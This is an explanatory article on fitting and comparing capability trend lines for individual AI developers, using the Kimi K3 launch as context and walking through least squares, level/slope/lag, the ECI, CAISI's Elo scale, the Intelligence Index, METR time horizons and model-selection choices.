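# Fitting and comparing capability trend lines for individual AI developers

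## What a developer trend line is and what it is used for

A developer trend line is a line, usually straight, fitted to the test results of one company's AI models, plotted against their release dates. Its slope shows how many points of measured capability the company gains per year. Analysts use these lines to compare companies, to estimate how many months one trails another, and to project when a trailing company might catch up.

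In July 2026 a single launch gave them plenty to do. On 16 July the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced its model Kimi K3, and the test results pointed in different directions. The launch announcement, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), conceded that the model overall "still trails" the most powerful proprietary models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet in the announcement's own table K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of 35 tests and Fable 5 on 12, by the count of the analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

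Outside testers found the same unevenness, but to a greater degree. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that K3 came first in a ranking of web-interface code based on human preferences, with 1,679 points to Fable 5's 1,631. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of expert-level mathematics problems, it got about 39 percent right, while some models from OpenAI and Anthropic come close to 90. A week after the launch, two government testing bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a corporate network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5.

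Commentators could choose among different results for Kimi K3, and they disagreed about what it meant for the American lead in AI. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) treated the lead as over. Shen (2026), in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, cited analysts who thought K3 could narrow the gap to "weeks". Nathan Lambert, in the newsletter Interconnects, guessed three to five months. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, pointed out that a preliminary overall score put the model "exactly on the Chinese trend line", which would mean the release was not unusual. To decide between these readings, scaling01 fitted lines to the past releases of the American and Chinese leaders, and then to those of individual companies, including Moonshot. Trend lines help here because whether a company is catching up depends on its earlier models and its competitors'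 models, as well as its latest release.

### Benchmarks, releases and the frontier

Each dot on such a chart has a height and a date. The height comes from a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Some benchmarks, such as FrontierMath, give the percentage of tasks solved, and others give a rating based on many comparisons between models. Because a single benchmark covers a narrow skill, and stops separating models once they all score near the top, most developer lines use an index that combines many benchmarks. One common index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from the research group Epoch AI, puts dozens of benchmarks on one open-ended scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Another, the Intelligence Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026), is a weighted average that runs from 0 to 100; K3 scored 57 on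 it and ranked third.

The date is the model's release date, when the developer first lets outsiders use it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* distinguishes closed from open-weight models by who holds the parameters (or weights), the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine its behaviour. The developer of a closed (or closed-weight) model keeps them private, and users reach the model only through channels that the developer controls. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters, run them and modify them. K3 was closed at first. On 16 July people could use it only through Moonshot's own services, and Moonshot promised the weights by 27 July. Open-weight models can still carry licence conditions. Willison (2026) noted that the K3 licence requires large businesses that sell access to models to sign a separate agreement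 with Moonshot, and that the company avoids the term "open source".

The frontier is the best score that any model in a stated group has reached up to a given date. It rises in steps and never falls. In Epoch AI's ECI data, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro set the frontier at 161.7 in April 2026, and Claude Fable 5 raised it to 162.5 in June. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July with a score of 161.1, did not change it. A very good model can therefore leave the frontier unchanged and still be an important point on its developer's trend line.

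Ten developers turn up again and again in these comparisons:

| Country | Developer | Main model families |
|---|---|---|
| United States | OpenAI | GPT, and the "o" series |
| United States | Anthropic | Claude |
| United States | Google | Gemini |
| United States | Meta | Llama, later Muse |
| United States | xAI | Grok |
| China | DeepSeek | DeepSeek |
| China | Alibaba | Qwen |
| China | Moonshot | Kimi |
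| China | Z.ai (Zhipu) | GLM |
| France | Mistral | Mistral |

Chinese models and open-weight models are overlapping but distinct groups. The best open-weight models have lately been Chinese and the best closed ones American, but OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, and Lambert observed in Interconnects that Alibaba had historically kept its largest models closed.

A developer line uses only one company's models. A national frontier line uses a country's best models, whichever company made them. Epoch AI makes this kind of national comparison when it says that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. K3 counts towards both Moonshot's line and China's, but the two lines can have different slopes.

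### Fitting a line to five releases

For example, a hypothetical company might release a model every three months for a year, with the five models scoring 140, 145, 148, 149 and 153 on an index. The scores rise unevenly, by 5, 3, 1 and 4 points. When they are plotted against time, no straight line passes through all five points, so the analyst looks for the line that comes closest to them overall.

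The vertical distance from the line to a dot is the residual, positive when the model scored above the line and negative when it scored below. The usual method, ordinary least squares, picks the line with the smallest sum of squared residuals. Squaring keeps positive and negative residuals from cancelling out, and it gives more weight to one large residual than to several small ones that add up to the same distance.

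For five dots the calculation fits on the back of an envelope. The average release date is half a year after the first release and the average score is 147. For each model, multiply its distance from the average date by its distance from the average score; the five products add up to 7.5. Then square each distance from the average date; those squares add up to 0.625. Dividing 7.5 by 0.625 gives the slope, 12 points per year. A least-squares line always passes through the point of averages, so half a year earlier it stood at 147 − 6 = 141. This starting height is the intercept. The whole line is then

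score = 141 + 12 × (years since the first release).

| Months since first release | Score | Height of the line | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 140 | 141 | −1 |
| 3 | 145 | 144 | +1 |
| 6 | 148 | 147 | +1 |
| 9 | 149 | 150 | −1 |
| 12 | 153 | 153 | 0 |

The intercept is the line's value for the company on day zero, not the first model's actual score of 140. If the analyst counts time from a different day, the intercept changes but the slope stays the same.

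Joining the first dot to the last is a quicker way to estimate the pace, and it gives 13 points per year. But this line ignores the three models in between and fits worse, with squared errors that add up to about 5.9, compared with 4 for the least-squares line. The shortcut would have been even less accurate if the last model had been unusually weak.

The formula can also be used for dates after month 12. At 15 months it gives 156, which is a projection for the company's next model, assuming the old pace holds. It would also give a figure for a date as distant as 2040.

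Real series are less regular. In Epoch AI's ECI data, Moonshot's models score 140.6 (Kimi K2, July 2025), 146.1 (November), 148.2 (January 2026), 151.0 (April), 150.5 (June) and 157.3 (K3, July 2026). The models are unevenly spaced in time, the June model scores slightly below the one before it, and K3 scores nearly seven points higher about five weeks later. The scores are also estimates. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for K3 is 154.7 to 159.7, so part of the unevenness may be measurement error.

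Developers release models only every few weeks or months, as scaling01 explained, and two companies' models rarely get exactly the same score, so comparing single models either overstates or understates the time gap between the companies. Trend lines even this out and also show whether the gap is growing. But they smooth over real changes of pace as well as noise, and scaling01 granted that this could disadvantage K3. If Moonshot really had sped up in July 2026, a line through its earlier releases would be slow to reflect it.

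### Level, slope and lag

Axios's article on K3 contains three different claims about the race between America and China. The first, that America's commanding lead "is gone", is about level, or who has the higher score today. The second, that China "can close the gap quickly", is about slope, or whose scores are rising faster. The third is that before K3, American policymakers had relied on estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. Those estimates are about lag, or the distance between the two in time. People read level, slope and lag off one chart, often in one glance, but knowing one does not settle the others.

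In a toy example, company A, the one in the table, has a line that starts at 141 on day zero and rises 12 points per year. Company B's line starts at 149 and rises 8 points per year. After one year, A's line is at 153 and B's is at 157.

- Level: B is ahead, by 4 points.
- Slope: A is improving faster, by 4 points per year.
- Lag: B's line passed 153 at month 6, so A is six months behind.

Company A is half a year behind company B but is improving 50% faster. Someone who hears only about the rates of improvement could easily suppose that A is ahead.

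Suppose instead that B still stands at 157 after a year, but with a slope of 16 rather than 8. B is still 4 points ahead, but its line passed 153 only three months ago, so A's lag has halved. A's prospects are nevertheless worse, because B's lead now grows by 4 points a year. With straight lines, the lag is the difference in level divided by the leader's slope, so the same difference gives a shorter lag when the leader is improving faster. A small lag is therefore weak evidence that the trailing company is catching up.

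The lag in these examples is measured backward, as the time since the leader had the follower's current score. According to scaling01, this is the usual sense, but lag can also be measured forward, as the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current score. In the original example, where B gains 8 points a year, A is six months behind by the backward measure but needs only four more months to reach 157 if it keeps its pace. The forward figure is uncertain because it is a forecast.

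Published comparisons often give a level and a lag together. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the closed frontier by four months on average, and by 8 ECI points. In December 2026, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported that Moonshot's later model Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched the level of a proprietary American model within 93 days and trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points on the Intelligence Index. The 93 days come from a different index, so no one can convert one figure into the other. Readers who see only the days will think Moonshot is close, which they may not conclude from the points alone.

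### Who draws these lines, and for what

Forecasters extend trend lines to predict future capabilities. Epoch AI fits straight lines to the models that set a record when they were released, and extends the current line to January 2027 with a band showing where the next record-setting model should fall. A forecaster who does the same for individual companies can ask which of them will hold the record by then.

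Government evaluators have a more immediate use for trend lines, because they care most about how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. The assessment of K3 by UK AISI and CAISI plots the model against a trend line of leading American models' cyber capability. Developers cannot control who uses an open-weight model, so the lag is roughly how long defenders have to prepare once closed models gain a capability. The Decoder reported AISI's warning that a shorter lag gives defenders less time. Lambert writes in Interconnects that the gap between open models and the closed frontier is a natural buffer against the risks, but a short one whether it is three months or nine. People also cite estimates of the lag when arguing over how strictly to regulate American developers and whether to restrict Chinese models.

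Developers also use trend lines to track their own progress. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, in which Anthropic describes its tests of the model, has a section on the model's "ECI Capability trajectory". The section is among the autonomy evaluations, a few pages after notes on how Anthropic applies a key capability threshold. A company that tracks itself this way is checking whether its own progress has sped up, regardless of how fast its rivals are improving.

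Investors in a data centre that will take years to pay for itself need to estimate how fast models will improve, whereas a business choosing a model this month can rely on today's scores and prices. Liu (2026), in *Another ‘DeepSeek moment’?*, wrote that trillions of dollars might rest on whether Chinese developers can match the American frontier with fewer advanced chips, because their success would weaken the case for America's spending on data centres. Four days after K3 appeared, the venture investor Tunguz (2026), in *Open Models Tack Toward the Frontier*, charted the best open and closed models since 2023 and concluded that open models keep catching up but have not materially led.

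## Capability scales and when their slopes can be compared

Two slopes are comparable only if a point stands for the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. Suppose company A's best model rises from 100 to 110 in a year and company B's from 140 to 148, so A looks faster. On a second scale that spreads strong models further apart, the same models go from 100 to 105 for A and from 140 to 152 for B. B is faster on this scale, even though both scales put the four models in the same order.

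The ratio of two slopes is guaranteed to stay the same only under a linear change of scale, such as Celsius to Fahrenheit, which multiplies every score by one factor and adds one constant. A change that stretches part of the scale more than the rest can alter the ratio or even change which slope is steeper. Comparing how long two developers took to cover the same range of scores avoids this problem. If A took 12 months to get from 140 to 150 and B took 18, A was faster over that range on every scale that keeps the scores in the same order. But a leader and a follower are usually at different levels, and then the comparison depends on how the scale is spaced.

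### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI rests on item response theory (IRT), a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of students and the difficulty of exam questions together, even when the students sat different exams. Here AI models are the students and whole benchmarks are the questions. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the core formula:

expected score = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

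- C_m is the capability of model m. This is its ECI score.
- D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, on the same scale. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.
- α_b determines how quickly scores rise as capability passes the difficulty. Epoch AI calls it the benchmark's slope. The forum discussion *A benchmark is a sensor* gives the name from testing theory, discrimination, which avoids confusion with the slope of a trend line.
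- σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

Epoch AI illustrates discrimination with two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4:

| | WeirdML (α = 0.08) | ARC-AGI (α = 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

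Under this formula, ECI steps are equal in the sense that ten more points multiply a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor, whether the model started at 100 or at 140. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and they equal e^(α_b(C_m − D_b)). The factor for ten points is e^0.8, or 2.2, on WeirdML and e^2.1, or 8.2, on ARC-AGI.

Two models can have comparable capability scores even if they have taken no benchmark in common. Suppose an easy benchmark and a hard one both have a discrimination of 0.1. An old model scores 50% on the easy one, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty. A newer model scores 88% on the easy one and 12% on the hard one. Since σ(2) is 0.88, its capability is 2/0.1 = 20 points above the easy benchmark's difficulty and, by symmetry, 20 points below the hard one's. The hard benchmark is therefore 40 points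 more difficult than the easy one. A third model that took only the hard benchmark and scored 50% must be 40 points more capable than the old model.

In practice nobody knows the discriminations beforehand, so the fit estimates them too, from many overlapping results. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Its fit did not use release dates, so the roughly straight rise of frontier scores over time is a finding, not an assumption. Epoch AI has since replaced this least-squares fit with a Bayesian one, which produces a range of plausible values for each model. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) gives better-justified uncertainty estimates as a reason for the change.

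The results determine distances only relative to each other. As Ho and colleagues point out, adding the same number to every capability and difficulty changes no predicted score. Neither does doubling all of them while halving every discrimination. Epoch AI chooses the zero and unit by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. A different choice would multiply every slope by the same factor, so it cannot distort a comparison of slopes. But a slope of 10 points a year means only that a company's models improve each year by half the gap between those two models. Epoch AI calls absolute slope values "meaningless" and relies on relative changes in slope.

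A model gets an ECI score only if at least four of its benchmark scores lie between 10% and 90%, after a correction that puts random guessing at zero. Scores near 0% or 100% carry little information about capability. On a benchmark with a discrimination of 0.1, moving from 50% to 60% takes about 4 points of capability, while moving from 98% to 99% takes about 7, so one lucky answer near the top could change a model's estimated capability more than a gain of ten percentage points in the middle would.

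Because Epoch AI fits all results jointly, new results can change old scores. Suppose another model takes both benchmarks from the example and scores 80% on the easy one and 12% on the hard one. These results imply a gap of only 34 points between the benchmarks. The joint fit would put the gap at about 37, between 34 and the earlier 40, and the third model would lose three points without being retested. If one company had released both the old model and the third one, its slope would fall by about 8%. Analysts who compare developers should therefore take all scores from the same edition of the index. The forum post *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* describes an alternative, ADeLe, which scores models against descriptions of what each task demands, so adding other models does not change existing scores.

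Epoch AI says that a 10-point jump on the ECI should "in theory" be as impressive from 100 to 110 as from 140 to 150. The ECI meets this condition of equal steps if benchmark scores follow the logistic curve and one number is enough to describe a model. Ho and colleagues concede that the second assumption is false and keep it for simplicity. In their data, Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and several did worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. If Epoch AI added a batch of coding tests that only recent models had taken, Anthropic's line could steepen and Google's flatten without any change in the models.

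The difficulty of the newest benchmarks is also uncertain because most models score close to zero on them, on the flat part of the curve. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates how hard these benchmarks are. The leaders' latest scores depend heavily on them and may change as more results come in.

### CAISI's scale

The US testing body CAISI also uses IRT, but on individual tasks instead of whole benchmarks, and with one parameter fewer. In its evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) gives the chance that model i solves task j as

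p = σ(θ_i − δ_j)

where θ_i is the model's capability and δ_j the task's difficulty. There is no discrimination parameter, so a given gain in capability multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task. This makes a step on CAISI's scale easier to interpret than a step on the ECI, at the price of a stronger assumption. CAISI chose the one-parameter version for its simplicity and strong predictive performance.

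CAISI converts θ into points it calls Elo and notes that every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. This matches the chess scale, on which 400 points multiply the odds by 10, so 200 points multiply them by √10, or about 3.16. In general, a difference of d points multiplies the odds by 10^(d/400), and one unit of θ equals 400/ln 10, or about 174 points. A model with a 50% chance of solving a task would have a 76% chance after gaining 200 points and a 91% chance after gaining 400.

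In CAISI's results, GPT-5.5 has 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro has 800. This 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving any single task are about 14 times as high. Differences on whole benchmarks are smaller. On CAISI's set of hacking challenges, GPT-5.5 solved 71% and DeepSeek V4 Pro an estimated 32%, an odds ratio of only about 5. One reason is that a benchmark mixes easy tasks that both models solve with hard ones that neither solves, so its average moves less than the chance of solving any one task. The same mixing helps explain why some benchmarks have a low discrimination, α_b, in the ECI. Ho and colleagues interpret α_b as reflecting the spread of difficulty among a benchmark's tasks.

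CAISI also gives equal weight to five domains (cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and to each benchmark within a domain. Its results table for DeepSeek V4 Pro has nine benchmarks, including three for mathematics and one for cyber, so the cyber benchmark counts as much as the three mathematics ones together. A company that improves fastest in cyber will therefore have a steeper line than if every benchmark counted equally.

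### The Intelligence Index and its ceiling

The Intelligence Index is a weighted average of test scores and does not model difficulty. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists nine tests in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning. The average is easy to understand and reproduce, but its ceiling of 100 makes trend lines flatten as scores approach it.

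For example, suppose ability rises by one unit a year at two companies, and one is always two years behind the other. Each model's score is 100 × σ(ability).

| Year | Leader's ability | Leader's score | Follower's ability | Follower's score | Gap in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 73 | −1 | 27 | 46 |
| 1 | 2 | 88 | 0 | 50 | 38 |
| 2 | 3 | 95 | 1 | 73 | 22 |

Straight lines fitted to the scores have slopes of about 11 points a year for the leader and 23 for the follower. The slopes differ because the leader's scores are close to the maximum, while the follower's are in the steep middle of the curve. The follower's lag in time never shrinks, even though extending the lines would predict that it catches up in about two more years.

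Near the bottom of the scale, the gap in points widens instead, even if the leader and follower improve equally fast. When a test is new and very hard, the leader's score starts to rise while the follower's is still close to zero. The gap in points can therefore grow and then shrink over the life of a single benchmark while the lag in months stays the same.

The usual fix is the logit transform, logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), which undoes the logistic curve. In the table, it turns the leader's 73%, 88% and 95% back into 1, 2 and 3, and the follower's scores into −1, 0 and 1. Both slopes are then 1, and the gap stays at 2. As on the IRT scales, steps of equal size now multiply the odds by the same factor.

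On a single benchmark, converting scores to logits works well except near 0% and 100%, where small errors in the score become large errors in the logit. Faulty questions can also put the real ceiling below 100%. If 5% of the answer keys are wrong, the best possible model scores about 95%, and its logit stops rising there too.

The logit can mislead when applied to an average of several benchmarks. Suppose a model scores 95% on one of an index's two tests and 5% on the other, so the average is 50% and its logit is 0. If the model improves by one logit unit on both tests, to 98.1% and 12.5%, the average rises to 55.3% and its logit to only 0.21. Had the model started at 50% on both tests, the same improvement would have raised the logit of the average by 1. The logit transform should therefore be applied to each test before averaging. This approach does not fit the Intelligence Index exactly,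 because 15% of the index's weight comes from AA-Briefcase, a test of office work that Artificial Analysis scores with Elo ratings from comparisons between models rather than as a share of tasks solved.

### When the tests change

Artificial Analysis deals with the ceiling by replacing tests that have become too easy. It released version 4.0 of its index in January 2026. Version 4.2, released on 4 September, dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, because models had saturated it (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The company had held back updates to keep the index stable through major model launches, but it changed two more tests in version 4.3, three days after version 4.2, and released version 5 on 27 October.

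Version 5 was the largest of these changes. Artificial Analysis added two tests, FrontierCode 2.0 for coding and Terminal-Bench-Science for scientific research tasks, upgraded three others and removed three. Private test sets or held-out answers now make up 60% of the index. The leader, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58, and the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro (whose weights Moonshot had not yet released), scored 46. The gap between the leader and open-weight models was therefore 12 points, up from 3 in version 4.3.

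Some of that widening comes from a stretched scale. Artificial Analysis runs the same model at several effort settings, which determine how much computation it spends on an answer, and the spread between scores at the lowest and highest settings gives a rough measure of the stretching. With version 5, that spread grew from 20 points to 29 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and from 10 to 20 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Stretching by similar factors would have turned a 3-point gap into only 4 to 6 points. The rest of the widening probably reflects different skills being tested. Terminal-Bench-Science and HLE-Diamond (a cleaned-up set of expert questions) together carry a quarter of the total weight and contribute about 7 points of Opus 5.5's 12-point lead over K3.1 Pro. Neither test is private, so the switch to private tests cannot explain all of the widening.

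Mixing index versions makes a developer's line misleading. Kimi K3 scored 57 in July and its successor K3.1 Pro scored 46 in October. An analyst who put both scores on one line would conclude that Moonshot had lost 11 points in three months. The leaders' line would also be misleading, though less obviously. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* shows GPT-5.2 at the top of version 4.0 with 51 points, only 7 below the top score in version 5, although the tests had become much harder in between.

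The Intelligence Index changes scale with each revision, so researchers who need long series have looked for alternatives. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, a study of how fast AI models lose revenue to newer ones, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) fitted their own IRT scale to Artificial Analysis's individual test results, with GPT-4o at zero. For models that this scale did not cover, they used a chain-linked index. Chain-linking joins successive versions of an index using models scored in both, so that the series records changes within each version but not the jump between them. Such models can be scarce. The website Globaia switched its chart of the AI race to the ECI in November 2026 because only the newest models had been re-scored for version 5 of the Intelligence Index.

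Artificial Analysis launched the Progress Index together with version 5 to compare models released years apart. *AI Trends* describes the index as an IRT estimate of general capability across the company's evaluations and plots the best-scoring effort setting of each model. The company says that the scale "stays consistent over time". It now uses the Progress Index for its charts of progress over time, by country and by open or closed weights, and keeps the Intelligence Index for ranking current models. Trend lines for individual developers should also use the Progress Index. The company's short description doesn't include the formula, the anchor models or the meaning of one point, so slopes on the Progress Index are best compared as ratios.

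### Time horizon

The scales so far have arbitrary units. Time horizon, the measure of the research organisation METR, has a natural one: human working time. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* breaks the calculation into three steps. Researchers record how long human experts take over each of many tasks. They then estimate how a model's chance of success falls as the human time rises. The horizon is the task length at which that chance crosses a threshold, usually 50%. In symbols, with t for the human time and h for the horizon,

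p = σ(β(log h − log t))

so that a task with t = h has an even chance of success. This has the same form as the ECI formula, with log h in place of capability and log t in place of difficulty. The difference is that people's working times supply the difficulties, whereas the ECI infers them from the models' own results.

Charts should also plot time horizons on a logarithmic axis. Suppose the leader's horizon doubles every six months, from 2 hours to 4 and then 8, while the follower's goes from 1 hour to 2 and then 4. The follower stays six months behind throughout, and on a logarithmic axis the two companies' lines are straight and parallel. On a linear axis, the gap grows from 1 hour to 4, so the leader appears to be pulling away. A percentage scale near its ceiling has the opposite effect, making the follower appear to catch up.

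A doubling time of d months is a slope of 12/d doublings a year. METR's older estimate of 7 months gives 1.7 doublings a year, so time horizons grow by a factor of 2^1.7, or about 3.3, each year. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* puts the more recent pace at about tenfold a year, which is 3.3 doublings, or one every 3.6 months. Because the relation is not linear, shortening the doubling time by two months adds half a doubling a year if it starts at 8 months, but three if it starts at 4. Anyone who averages or subtracts the pace of several companies should therefore use doublings per year.

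Treating the step from 1 hour to 2 as equal to the step from 8 to 16 is also an assumption, but it can be checked against another scale. Ho and colleagues found that the logarithm of the time horizon rises nearly in a straight line with their capability score, with an R² of 0.85, so the line accounts for 85% of the variation. By their formula, the frontier's pace of 0.55 units a year multiplies horizons by 7.6 annually, a doubling about every four months (the paper's main text gives five). According to Epoch AI, 5 points on the ECI corresponded to roughly one doubling when the index launched, so a company gaining 15 points a year would double its horizon about every four months. This roughly linear relationship is reassuring about the spacing of both scales, but the two are no longer fully separate, because Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* now lists METR's time horizons.

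Time horizons also have a ceiling, set by the longest tasks in the collection. Once a model solves most of those, its 50% point lies beyond any task people have been timed on, and the estimate becomes an extrapolation. METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones in its version 1.1, so its series also has breaks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in the full title of their November METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure".

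### The same ranking with different spacing

Similar rankings of models on two capability indexes are weak support for a slope, though people often cite them to defend an index. The clearest evidence comes from *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), which studies how fast the price of AI falls at constant quality. To hold quality constant, Zhu fitted an IRT scale to 4,605 scores of 782 models, with ten older benchmarks as anchors linking earlier models to later ones.

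Zhu then checked whether the anchors worked the same way for models of different release years. Six of the nine testable anchors did not. This would be expected if benchmark questions had leaked into later models' training data (contamination), though models from different years also differ in other ways. When Zhu refitted the scale without those six, the old and new rankings of 496 models were nearly identical (correlation 0.998), but the estimated yearly fall in price changed a good deal. Zhu measures that fall in log points, where 0.89 is a fall of 59% a year and 0.38 a fall of 32%.

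| How Zhu treated errors in the capability scores | Yearly fall, all ten anchors | Yearly fall, six anchors dropped | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored them | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| Shrank uncertain scores towards those of similar models | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Drew many plausible scores for each model (the method chosen in advance) | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.17 |

The differences in the first two rows are clearly above zero. The 95% interval for the third runs from −0.32 to 0.67, so Zhu could not establish any change with the method chosen in advance.

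The rate changed because it depends on the distances between models. If a new model costs the same as an old one but is more capable, the price of capability has fallen. The size of the drop depends on how much more capable the new model is and on what buyers pay for the extra capability. Dropping the six anchors changed the spacing of the models and roughly halved the estimated price of a unit of capability. Zhu concludes that agreement on rankings "does not license claims about levels or increments".

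The warning applies to a developer's slope, because a slope is made of increments, but the size of Zhu's effect does not. In these data, removing six of the ten anchors changed the relation between capability and price but barely changed the general pace of progress. The average capability of the models on sale rose by 1.48 standard deviations with all ten anchors and by 1.55 without the six. An analyst who wants to know whether two companies' slopes depend on suspect benchmarks has to refit the scale without them and compare the slopes directly, even if the rank correlation is high.

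Zhu also found that the most capable models have the most precise scores, because companies and leaderboards test them on more benchmarks. The typical error was about twice as large for models from 2024 as for models from 2026. The earliest scores on a developer's trend line are therefore often the least precise, and errors in them change the line's slope.

### Benchmark eras

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) at the research firm SemiAnalysis reject long trend lines. They argue that people design each benchmark to separate the models of the day, then move on to others once developers have pushed up their scores enough to saturate it. They divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning, and agentic, in which models carry out long tasks with tools) and measure each with its own benchmarks. Within an era, they set the best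 result on each benchmark to 100, score the other models relative to it, and average each model's scores.

On this measure, open models trailed by 35.8 points near the start of the first era and by 12.1 at the start of the second. These gaps can't be compared, because the two eras use different tests and different models to define 100. Catch-up time, the number of months open models needed to catch up with an era's first closed model, can be compared because a month is the same in every era. In the reasoning era, DeepSeek's updated R1 took 8.5 months to close the gap. In the agentic era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after 6. The authors conclude that catch-up time halves with each era, but this is based on only three eras and depends on which model opens each one.

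A joined scale like the ECI is the natural way to connect the eras. Models tested on benchmarks from two neighbouring eras link them, just as the middle model linked the easy and hard benchmarks earlier. The ECI's benchmarks range from WinoGrande and GSM8K, which are now too easy for current models, to recent agentic tests such as DeepSWE. An analyst can therefore fit a single trend line to a company's models across all three eras and test whether its pace changed at the boundaries, instead of assuming that a new trend began at each one.

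The reply works only as far as tests from different eras measure the same underlying ability. Some evidence suggests they do. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), a study of 39 models and 14 benchmarks from 2019 to 2025, found that scores on very different tests rose together. But it also describes a "moving battery", a changing set of informative tests that makes comparisons over time harder. Zhu could not tell from the available data whether capability has one dimension or several. If skill at agentic work is partly a separate ability, what a joined scale measures will gradually change, and a company that specialised early in such work will seem to accelerate when the new tests arrive.

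The data are also poorest for the links between eras. In Zhu's panel, developers reported 40% of the scores on the ten anchors, against 19% on the other benchmarks, and six of the anchors failed the check for consistency across release years. Comparisons of two companies' slopes over the same recent year are more reliable, because the same current tests determine both slopes. A claim that one company has improved faster than another since 2023 also depends on the old links, so an analyst who makes it should show that it still holds without the suspect ones.

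## Choosing which models and dates go into a developer's line

Before fitting a line, an analyst has to decide which models, settings and dates to use, and these choices can change the slope more than new scores do. A company may release a dozen models in a year, many with several settings and more than one plausible date. Some models have no score on the chosen scale, and others are never released to the public.

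### Which models count

An analyst can include every model a developer has released, only its flagships (the top model in each generation), or only its record-setters (models that scored higher than all of the developer's earlier ones). Google's Gemini models, which come in three sizes (Pro, Flash and Flash-Lite), show how much this choice matters. The scores below are ECI scores from Epoch AI's September 2026 data.

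| Release date | Gemini model | ECI | Flagship | Record-setter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2025 | 2.5 Pro | 144.6 | yes | yes |
| 17 April 2025 | 2.5 Flash | 140.8 | | |
| 6 May 2025 | 2.5 Pro (update) | 143.0 | yes | |
| 20 May 2025 | 2.5 Flash (update) | 142.3 | | |
| 5 June 2025 | 2.5 Pro (update) | 145.8 | yes | yes |
| 17 June 2025 | 2.5 Flash (update) | 140.5 | | |
| 25 September 2025 | 2.5 Flash (update) | 143.4 | | |
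| 18 November 2025 | 3 Pro | 153.1 | yes | yes |
| 17 December 2025 | 3 Flash | 151.7 | | |
| 19 February 2026 | 3.1 Pro | 154.6 | yes | yes |
| 3 March 2026 | 3.1 Flash-Lite | 145.2 | | |
| 19 May 2026 | 3.5 Flash | 154.4 | | |
| 21 July 2026 | 3.5 Flash-Lite | 145.2 | | |
| 21 July 2026 | 3.6 Flash | 154.1 | | |
| 13 August 2026 | 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | | yes |

Least-squares lines through these models have the following slopes, in ECI points per year:

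| Rule | Slope, all data | Slope, data up to February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All releases | 8.5 | 14.3 |
| Flagships only | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| Record-setters only | 9.7 | 12.2 |

With all the data, the flagship line is more than 50% steeper than the line through all releases. If the data stop in February, the all-releases line is the steepest. The weaker Flash models lowered the start of the all-releases line in spring 2025, and the two Flash-Lite models lowered its end in 2026. Without the Flash-Lite models, its slope would be 11.2 instead of 8.5. The slope therefore depends partly on when Google launched its cheapest models. Including every release also gives extra weight to launches with several model sizes. For example, the three GPT-5.6 models that OpenAI released on 9 July 2026, with scores of 161.1, 158.9 and 156.2, would count as three points.

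The flagship rule relies on the company's product names. These data include no Google Pro model released after February 2026, so Google's flagship line ends then. The line leaves out Gemini 3.7 Flash, which scored higher than any of the Pro models.

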